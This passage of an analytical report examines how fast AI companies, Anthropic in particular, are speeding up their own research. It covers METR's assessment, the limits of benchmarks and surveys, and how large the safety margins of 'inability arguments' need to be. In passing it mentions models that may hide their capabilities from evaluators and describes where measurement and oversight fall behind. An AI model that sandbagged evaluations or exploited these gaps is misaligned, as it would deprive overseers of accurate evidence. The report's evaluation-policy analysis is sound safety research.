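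Agents could speed up research a lot without being able to do all of it alone. In both tests the agents worked without a researcher to guide them, whereas an AI company's staff can step in at any time. The agents in the Kirgis test succeeded at work that can take a person weeks and failed mainly at decisions that take a person little time, such as whether an experiment is large enough to rule out an idea. A researcher who made those decisions and left the rest to the agents could work much faster. Kirgis and colleagues mention one such case, in which OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

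Agents may also be better suited to much of AI development than to open research questions. PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can improve an existing model's scores, which is a fixed and easily measured goal. The best result rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% by August 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested seven models on 36 long AI research tasks, describes current agents as closer to "engineering optimizers" than to autonomous researchers. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development is optimisation of this kind, and they caution that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit its pace.

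The tested models may also be weaker than those AI companies use internally. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and this may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test. The staff who report a twelvefold uplift were using internal models.

Even so, the two tests make the highest estimates of uplift harder to believe. A tenfold uplift requires the work researchers still do, including choosing questions, judging results and checking the AI's work, to take no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. If this work takes a fifth of that time, the uplift cannot exceed 5. At an uplift of 5, with equal weights for labour and experiment compute, algorithmic gains would come about 2.2 times as fast. The acceleration factor would then be 1.6 if algorithms supply half of all growth, or 1.8 if they supply two thirds.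 Extra experiment compute could raise the factor to 2.

An acceleration factor of that size is enough to cut validity periods by 40% or more. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its models cannot do research on their own, even as those models shorten how long its arguments about cyberattacks or biological weapons stay valid.

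## How acceleration is measured, and why it is noticed late

The acceleration factor of 2 in the examples above comes mainly from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR dates the speed-up to October 2025, thirteen months earlier. The inability argument in the earlier example lasts about eight months at the doubled pace. If a developer had made that argument when the speed-up began, it would have been out of date for about five months by the time the public could read about the change in pace.

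### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not test those models itself. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026) reports that METR had to request material item by item and that Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive.

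The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 AECI points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. Most of the METR team concluded from this and from unpublished evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

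The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR says the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

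The table applies these figures to the example, in which the argument lasts 16 months without acceleration. It assumes that when the index rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Validity period in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 | 8 months |
| 95% confidence interval of that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 10 to 6 months |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 14 to 5 months |
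| Other developers' models included | 1.4 | 11 months |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that evaluators can grade. METR is less sure that progress in broader abilities has sped up as much. The factor of 2 may therefore be too high for a danger that depends on open-ended judgement.

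METR also tried to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. This requires knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed in October 2026 without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. METR illustrates the calculation with invented numbers, which PyTorchKR repeats. In the example, a quantity used to double each year, now grows ninefold, and would grow threefold without AI. Progress is then about 3.2 times as fast as before (log 9 / log 2), but AI accounts for a factor of only 2 (log 9 / log 3).

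METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits the public scores well, and it would make further acceleration less likely,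 since a company can adopt a new training method only once. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI might answer the objection, but Anthropic redacted them.

METR said Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists among the missing material key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Outsiders can therefore examine the change in the index but have to take the 80% on trust.

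### Estimating a slope from a few models

A capability index treats every benchmark result as evidence about two unknowns, the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. In the standard version, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and k that best match all the results together. A model that scores near 100% on most benchmarks is hard to place, because only the few difficult ones still distinguish it from a stronger model. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. The result also depends on what the analyst assumes about the spread of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

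The analyst then plots capability against time and looks for a change of slope. Epoch AI has compared several shapes for such trends, including a straight line, a line with one break, and various curves. It decides whether to include a break by using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. When only a few models came after the break, including it is unlikely to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

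The uncertainty in a slope has a simple formula if n models are evenly spaced over a period of D years and their scores scatter around the line with standard deviation σ:

standard error = (σ/D) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

Suppose that a company finishes a model every two months, that scores scatter by 3 points, and that the slope jumps from 15 to 29 points a year on a known date. The 95% interval for the new slope then narrows as follows:

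| Months since the change | Models | Interval for the new slope (points a year) | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 to 54 | 0.3 to 3.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 13 to 45 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 18 to 40 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 12 | 7 | 22 to 36 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

The interval excludes the old slope of 15 only after about eight months. By then, models in the example have gained four doublings, slightly more than the whole margin. These figures are optimistic, because a real analyst doesn't know the date of the change or the exact scatter.

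The choice of models adds further uncertainty. According to Brinsa, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers errors in each model's score but not the decision about which models to include. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to refit METR's graph in several ways. One version had a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

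Time horizons have this problem too, because equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling rate measured partly over that easier range is too fast for longer tasks, and would make a later acceleration look smaller than it was.

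### Why the evidence comes late

Benchmark trends show a change in pace only after it has happened, partly because a benchmark score reflects research the company has already finished. Researchers need time to learn how to use a new assistant well, and then to run experiments and train a model on what they find. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later stages.

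Averaging adds another delay. A slope measured over twelve months gives the average pace for that period, which understates the current pace if progress is still speeding up. For instance, if the pace doubles every year, the pace at the end of a year is about 1.4 times that year's average. An average acceleration factor of 1.9 would then mean a current factor of about 2.6.

People outside the company also see fewer models. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of internal models rule out the explanation that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, which would be plausible from the public models alone. Including the internal scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated the internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. In the calculation above, an analyst who saw one model a month instead of one every two months could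 exclude the old slope after about six months instead of eight.

When Mythos Preview was new, an outsider had good reasons to wait for more data. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that a single model hardly changes the best estimate of a trend. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a slow period. It could also have trained an unusually large model, which brings future progress forward but is hard to repeat. Even well-informed people had expected less than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

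Review also takes time. METR gave Anthropic its full report of about 100 pages on October 22, and the redacted version came out two weeks later. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Some evidence is out of date by the time it has been collected. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy in February, it said that its models passed most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a biology laboratory to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful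 models are available by the end.

If a trial takes six months and the time horizon doubles every four months, newer models are 1.5 doublings ahead when the results arrive. If it doubles every two months, they are three doublings ahead, which is more than three quarters of the margin in the example. A reassuring result would still be true of the model in the trial, but to apply it to the newest model, the developer would also need to show that the extra ability doesn't matter.

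### Indicators that move earlier

A developer can get earlier warning from leading indicators, which measure AI's effect on research before that research produces a stronger model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as AI research tests, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, and spending on labour and compute. It recommends using several together, since no single measure follows automation perfectly.

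| Indicator | When it moves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Soon after staff get a new model | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Code written by AI | As staff hand over more coding | More code may not mean better research |
| Algorithmic efficiency | When experiments succeed, before the next large model is trained | Gains in small experiments may not carry over to large models |
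| Research spending | When the company changes its budget | Prices and expectations also affect it |
| Capability index | After training and testing | A few models determine the slope |

Staff surveys show acceleration soonest but are the easiest to misread. The informal uplift figure of 12 at Anthropic came from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical even of a fourfold labour uplift.

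Repeated surveys can be more useful than a single one. If employees always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the error cancels when the company compares two surveys. According to PyTorchKR, METR also cares more about whether the uplift's growth has changed than about how large the uplift is, since ideas get harder to find.

One advantage of measuring code is that a company can do it automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged. This share becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, because a small rise can then reflect a large change. For example, a rise from 80% to 90% halves the share of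 code that people write.

Tests of particular research skills can also exaggerate acceleration. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is strong evidence that models became better at optimising code. Anthropic's overall progress did not speed up nearly as much, because faster training code is only one of many things a better model requires.

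Algorithmic efficiency is probably the best early indicator, since it comes directly before capability in the chain of effects and should change more than the capability index does. But companies keep this information secret, and Anthropic's redactions included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can estimate research spending more easily. A growing share of spending on compute may mean that AI is replacing human work, but it may also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company is planning a larger model.

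### Whether testing speeds up too

AI can do much of the routine work of testing, such as writing new tasks, running them in parallel and searching long records for signs of cheating. Chan and colleagues expect AI assistance to speed up the development of oversight tools too, and AI agents leave more detailed records of their work than people do.

Other parts of testing depend on people or physical processes. Cells in a laboratory don't grow faster when AI research speeds up. To confirm that a task takes a person 40 hours, a company has to pay someone to work on it for 40 hours. Chan and colleagues warn that human and institutional responses may not accelerate with AI progress, and that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Evaluators also have to check the work of AI assistants, particularly when the assistant is the model under test and may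 have a reason to hide what it can do. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

In the earlier example, the usable period, T − L, was 13 months, where L was two weeks for testing, a month for review and six weeks for new protections. The table shows how much of those 13 months remains if development becomes two or four times as fast and AI speeds up those three steps by the same factor or not at all.

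| Steps that speed up with development | Usable period at twice the pace | Usable period at four times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 months | 0.9 months |
| Testing only | 5.0 months | 1.3 months |
| Testing and review | 5.5 months | 2.0 months |
| Testing, review and new protections | 6.3 months | 3.1 months |

Faster testing alone saves little, because the tests take only two of the thirteen weeks. Faster review and having other protections ready save more. Even if every step speeds up as much as development does, the usable period halves each time the pace of development doubles.

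Some steps will probably not keep pace. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, even though Anthropic gave the team free AI use for data analysis. Reviewers could work faster if the company supplied the same data continuously and agreed in advance on what the reviewers could publish, but they would still need time to interview staff and settle disagreements about ambiguous evidence. A developer that expects AI to shorten these steps should base L on how long they have recently taken, and reduce L only after they have become faster.

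## A case from 2026: Anthropic's claim that its models could not automate research

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because they could not yet replace even its junior researchers. In November, it told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. The claim about the February models was probably true, but Anthropic kept building stronger models and each time found it harder to establish what they could not do.

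The danger is indirect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself. Anthropic tests its models only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which probably suits current models best. Faster AI progress could also very quickly bring about the other dangers in the policy, including biological weapons.

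### A survey in place of tests

Anthropic made the February argument in its first risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It considered this enough to call the risk low for now, and it rated the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe in this way as very low.

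Such a claim usually rests on tests that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from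 an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the count.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument

The lowest option employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to give the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. If the true chance were 20% in every three-month period, employees could correctly answer "unlikely" in four surveys in a row, yet the chance of the model reaching the threshold within that year would be 59%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

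METR considered the follow-up conversations a smaller problem. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although METR, which had read only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. The choice of whom to contact seems a more serious weakness, because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have revealed it.

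The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached a higher capability level. The key question appeared in a table of questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Because of its own trials with software developers, METR already doubted that people can judge how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time using a model could estimate the most it might do with better elicitation.

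METR's objection about acceleration was to the argument itself, so it would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. AI could carry out all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not fully automated research, even if progress had become many times faster. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was unsure whether that was enough to call the risk low.

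The step from AI research to other fields had a similar gap. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy, assuming that dangerous automation would appear there first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several fields. If the assumption were wrong, a model could be a poor AI researcher and still be dangerous in another science.

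METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR had done its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. These helped but were not enough on their own. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

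A developer cannot use this kind of evidence to support a decision to release a model, because it comes from months of public use after the release. By the time METR completed its review on April 27, Anthropic had already introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review explicitly excludes. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 held up because of outside evidence that could not be applied to its successor.

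### Less evidence about stronger models

By June, METR's tests could no longer provide the same reassurance. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit. METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to establish one from tests alone.

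METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Its results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. These are reasonable grounds for the judgement, but weaker than a clear failure on a suitable set of tests.

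Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering models up to July 15. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had built two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Employees were heavily using Model 2, the stronger one, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Because Anthropic had not released it, there was no record of public use like the one that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

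The available measurements of Model 2 are hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. If so, the index would understate how much the model could speed up research.

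In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as unchanged but held "with noticeably less conviction", because the company's best task-based tests were saturated. In February, Anthropic had called the general risk low and the risk of a catastrophe from its existing models very low, so whether the rating changed depends on which of these statements it is compared with. The loss of confidence is clearer, since Anthropic itself said it was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold.

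### A factor just below 2

In August, Anthropic also had to argue that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, because METR had found that the February argument left out the possibility that it had. Anthropic now used leading indicators, as METR had recommended in its first review, and said in the public report that they pointed to an acceleration factor of less than 2.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures for one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

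Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but they give very different impressions. In the earlier example, where an inability argument lasts 16 months at the old pace, a factor of 2 instead of 1.97 shortens its lifetime by only about four days. No existing measurement can distinguish the two values, so a reader who learned only that the factor was below 2 could not tell whether the company was years away from 2 or had effectively reached it.

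In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible, without claiming it was likely, that they had crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

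Anthropic published further estimates in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and safety at release. Mowshowitz gives a factor of at least 1.5 from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. METR separately estimated the factor at about 1.9 in November. The August estimate had already been close to 2. These figures do not show how the pace changed from month to month, because they come from different measures and sets of models, and "at least 1.5" is a minimum.

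They do show how long it stayed uncertain whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. A company could honestly cite 1.5, 1.7 or 1.97 as evidence that it had not reached 2. But with uncertainty as large as METR's, none of these estimates could rule out that it had.

### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. This is much more demanding than replacing one entry-level researcher, the ability the February survey covered.

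The second route is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic meets this condition if it observes or expects progress at twice the old rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A doubling that comes from extra staff or computing power alone therefore does not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold in a year. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace from doubling researchers' productivity.

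The new pace has to be twice each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline helps avoid mistaking a recovery from a slow period for acceleration, but Anthropic then has to determine whether AI caused earlier speed-ups.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index and then gained 20 points a year for three generations. The company would now have to reach 40 points a year to meet the threshold if AI had little to do with the increase, but only 30 if AI caused it, because the baseline would then remain at 15. At 32 points a year, the company could be judged to have met the threshold or not, depending on whether the earlier increase is attributed to AI.

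According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed that its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast. Its verdict on the threshold therefore depended on a judgement about what was causing the progress, which benchmark scores could not settle.

The definition was also new. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy in February and had reached version 3.4 by July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. Mowshowitz found the later wording on AI research more specific and harder to understand, but acceptable, and is more worried that developers will make changes that seem harmless to a threshold when they cross it. In this case, the changes did not stop Anthropic from eventually saying that it had met the threshold.

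### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and US law required it to describe the risks of its business to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document for the share sale, is dated October 26. The company amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner compares the wording of the three versions.

In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that it had already failed to identify such an acceleration in time. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research.

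Any developer that relies on an inability argument needs to learn about faster progress early enough to shorten the argument's validity period. Anthropic noticed late, even though it had more information about its own models than any outsider. This actual failure is stronger evidence of the problem than a general warning about lagging benchmarks.

It is less clear why Anthropic changed the wording when it did. The dates alone do not show that Anthropic learned between October 26 and November 2 of a past acceleration. It already had METR's full assessment when it made the first filing, and a company may revise its description of risks because lawyers or regulators ask for more detail.

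On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The next day, in the second amendment, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had seen its current models do.

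The policy allows both statements to be true. The system card is about one model, Mythos 5.2, which can be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers even if the company expects its next models to double the pace of progress. The second route needs only that expectation. Testing a single model for this route would also make little sense, because a rate of progress can only be measured over several models.

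Using expectations gives a company more time to respond when the pace is rising. Suppose the acceleration factor is 1.7 and the pace doubles every year. The factor would reach 2 in slightly less than three months, about as long as testing, review and new protections took in the earlier example. A company that acted on its forecast could begin that work at 1.7 instead of waiting until it observed a factor of 2.

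The disadvantage is that outsiders have much less to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Outsiders could read that the company had met the threshold, but they could not judge whether its forecast was sound or whether it could have made the same forecast months earlier.

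Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The threshold is meant to give early warning, and a paragraph in an amended share prospectus is a poor way to inform the people who might need to respond.

### Which part of the argument failed

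The evidence was the first part of the argument to fail, and it had failed by February. Once its models had saturated the tests, Anthropic needed another way to show that full automation was very unlikely. No answer to the employee survey could show this, because the survey put every chance below 50% into one category. METR's outside evidence supported the same conclusion, but it did not make the argument sound for later models, which METR found harder to test and Anthropic sometimes kept for internal use.

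The claim that Anthropic's models could not fully automate research held up better. Anthropic still considered it true of Mythos 5.2 in November, and METR's observations of Mythos 5 in June support it for that earlier model. That is not enough to defend the original inability argument, which, as METR had objected, treated full automation as the only danger. By November, Anthropic expected dangerous acceleration from models that might still need human researchers.

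The claim that the pace had not doubled is harder to judge. It was doubtful by mid-July, about five months after the first risk report, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it was still true. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded in November, from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's decision did not settle whether the pace had already doubled, because the company based that decision on what it expected to happen next.

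The definition is part of the difficulty. It was better to include acceleration than to consider only full automation, and including expectations let Anthropic act before a slow benchmark trend confirmed the change. But the policy combines an exact factor of 2 with a baseline nobody can observe and a judgement about causes, so well-informed people can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether a company has met the threshold. A developer that keeps its models in use until everyone agrees may wait too long.

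METR's conclusion that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe did not depend on resolving this disagreement. Faster research is dangerous mainly because it can produce much more capable models before anyone has prepared for them, so a company can cross the threshold while its current models remain fairly safe. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold calls for much stronger security, comprehensive monitoring of AI development and systematic tests of whether its models are pursuing unintended goals. In the passages Zinner quotes from the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

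## Margins: how far below the threshold a model must be

A developer that keeps relying on an inability argument until a model reaches the capability threshold will have a dangerous model before it has protections for it. It needs to stop earlier, with enough margin to cover measurement error, ability that the tests did not bring out, progress until the next assessment, and further progress while the developer responds.

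### The sum

In doublings of the time horizon, the required margin is

M = e + u + (I + R)/d

where e is the allowance for measurement error, u is the allowance for ability not yet elicited, I is the time until the next assessment, R is the time needed to respond, and d is the doubling time. The threshold must then be at least 2^M times the measured horizon. This reverses the earlier lifetime formula, which started from a margin and gave the time it would last.

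Suppose a developer assesses its models every six months and needs two months to respond. It allows half a doubling for elicitation and 1.1 doublings for error.

| Allowance | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress until the next assessment (6 months) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Progress during the response (2 months) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ability not yet elicited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
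| Measurement error | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total doublings | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Threshold divided by measured horizon | 12 | 49 |

In the earlier example, the inability argument fails at a horizon of 40 hours. At the slower pace, the developer could use the argument for a model with a measured horizon of up to 3.3 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2.7 hours, would just qualify. At the faster pace, the limit drops to about 50 minutes, and the same model would far exceed it.

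The pace is also the hardest of these quantities to know. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the developer in the example starts from one doubling every four months, the threshold must be 18 times the measured horizon at an acceleration factor of 1.3, and nearly 200 times at a factor of 3.

Adding the allowances assumes that the measurement and the elicitation both turn out badly. If the two errors were independent, the developer could combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.2 doublings instead of 1.6. The required multiples would fall from 12 to 9 and from 49 to 37. The reduction is small because most of the margin covers progress, which the developer should expect.

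### How large the allowances should be

The 1.1 doublings for error come from METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.2 times the estimate. The interval can be much wider for stronger models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the upper end 2.5 doublings above the estimate. If the margin allows 2.5 doublings for error, the threshold would have to be 31 times the measured horizon at the slower pace and about 124 times at the faster one.

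The interval is wide because the test had too few hard tasks left. Only 19 of the software tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Evaluators can narrow the interval by building more long tasks. After METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, which reduces the margin needed by 0.9 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the developer would have to shorten the time between assessments by almost four months to get the same reduction.

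Repeating the test on other models does not remove the error in a horizon measurement. According to METR, errors in different horizon measurements are highly correlated, since much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Tasks that make one model look weaker than it is will probably do the same to its successor. The human times behind the tasks can have a similar effect, which the confidence interval does not include. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling.

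Allowing half a doubling for elicitation means assuming that better tools and prompts would lengthen the horizon by 40%. This seems reasonable for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, and two alternative scaffolds appeared to do worse than METR's own. But the larger token budget in AISI's cyber tests lengthened one model's horizon sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. A developer using 2.6 instead of 0.5 would need a threshold 51 times the measured horizon, even at the slower pace. Developers should therefore base the allowance on tests of the dangerous kind of task, with budgets as large as an attacker might use.

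Counting in doublings also overstates the margin for short tasks, because Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose the threshold is two hours and the developer requires a horizon twelve times shorter, or ten minutes. Of the 3.6 doublings between them, 1.6 fall between 10 and 30 minutes, where a model needs little improvement to advance. The real margin would be closer to two doublings, which is enough to cover progress but neither kind of error.

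### Two assessments with a forecast built in

METR made inability arguments of this kind when it assessed two OpenAI models in 2025. It asked whether either model, or one that OpenAI might soon build from it, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster or survive and spread without human help.

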